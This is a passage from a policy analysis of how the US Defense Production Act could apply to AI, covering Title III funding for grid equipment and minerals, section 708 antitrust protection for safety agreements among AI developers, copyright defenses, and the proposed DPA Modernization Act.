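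In June 2022, Biden declared transformers and other grid components essential to national defense, making them eligible for Title III support. A large data center can wait years for transformers, so making more of them could speed up AI projects even if the program does not mention AI. Trump made natural gas infrastructure eligible in April 2026, and did the same for oil production and refining on October 22. The October memo cited financing problems, slow permits and supply bottlenecks as reasons for the lack of timely supply, according to Reuters' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*. Gas plants supply many data centers, but oil generates little of America's electricity.

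Minerals have a clearer connection to chips. Trump invoked Title III for domestic mineral production in March 2025, and the Pentagon's request for fiscal year 2027 includes $6.4 billion for strategic and critical materials, according to the Congressional Research Service. New sources of gallium and germanium would weaken China's main means of retaliating against the chip controls. But mines and refineries take years to build, so this money will do little if China's suspended export ban resumes in January 2027.

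Title III could also, in principle, pay for AI data centers. But the president normally has to find that industry can't provide what the country needs in time without government help, and the largest developers have raised tens of billions of dollars privately. Projects costing more than $50 million also need an act of Congress unless the president waives the requirement in an emergency. At $30,000 a chip, $50 million would buy fewer than 1,700 H100s.

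### Shielding cooperation from antitrust law

Competitors that agree to limit production or delay a product can violate antitrust law, even if they do so for a good reason. Section 708 lets them cooperate under government supervision. The president must first find that there may be a direct threat to national defense or its preparedness programs. Officials then draw up an agreement with the companies, and the attorney general must find that no less anticompetitive agreement would achieve the same purpose. Companies that follow the approved agreement can use it as a defense in an antitrust suit. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate the supply of medical equipment during the pandemic.

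On June 11, 2026, Trump invoked section 708 for munitions. Michael Cadenazzi, the Pentagon official responsible for industrial policy, said he wanted suppliers to discuss shortages and production problems with one another and "essentially collude" (Roque 2026, *Pentagon aims to sidestep potential 'collusion' through Defense Production Act*). For example, three missile makers that depend on the same supplier of rocket motors could plan who gets the motors first instead of bidding against each other.

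AI developers could use the same protection. Suppose three companies want to agree not to release models that can carry out serious cyberattacks until they have tested a common defense. Customers might sue them for holding back products. An approved agreement would give the companies a legal defense, and because section 708 is permanent, the agreement would keep its legal basis even if the rest of the DPA lapsed. The main difficulty would be stopping the companies from using safety talks to fix prices or keep out smaller competitors. Government supervision reduces that risk but depends on officials who understand what the companies are discussing.

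Senators have tried a separate route. Earlier in 2026 they secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defense bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). An exemption in a new law could let companies cooperate without the presidential finding and the attorney general's review, which would make cooperation faster but remove some of the checks.

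In *Anthropic's Settlement Shows the U.S. Can't Afford AI Copyright Lawsuits*, Stewart Baker (2025) urged Trump to invoke the DPA against copyright lawsuits after Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one. He argued that such payments hurt the United States and help China. Section 707 might protect a developer that used copyrighted books because a government order required it to. But a court would have to accept that the order was a real defense measure and not a way to cancel authors' rights, and authors could still demand compensation from the government for taking their property.

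### What H.R. 7688 would change

The DPA Modernization Act would raise the maximum fine for disobeying a Title I order to $100,000. It would also delete "or appropriate" from the main Title I power, so an order would have to be necessary for national defense. That change would have helped Anthropic, since the Pentagon could have bought other companies' models.

The Congressional Research Service reads the bill as limiting Title I to declared emergencies, but the condition may be narrower. The US House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), as introduced, attaches the condition to a subsection that restricts control over the "general distribution" of a material in the civilian market. An order to one company to supply the Pentagon does not obviously control general distribution. On this reading, the condition would not affect ordinary rated orders and would not have prevented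 an order to Anthropic. Even on the broader reading, a president could often find a declared national emergency that fits, because dozens are in force at any time.

Another provision would let agencies waive or revise regulations to speed up purchases of critical technologies under Title I. If AI models count as critical technologies, an agency might use the provision to set aside a company's grounds for refusing an order.

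The bill's changes to Title III are clearer. Larger projects would no longer need an act of Congress, and the DPA fund could carry over up to $2 billion each year, up from $750 million. The government could buy shares only in companies that can't raise the money privately on reasonable terms, and its total holding would have to stay below 15 percent. Most frontier developers would not qualify as long as investors keep funding them.

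None of these changes would settle whether the government can compel a company to make a product it does not sell. Congress could settle that question by adding a sentence to Title I. If the bill's sponsors reintroduce it in 2027, it is the most likely place for the addition.
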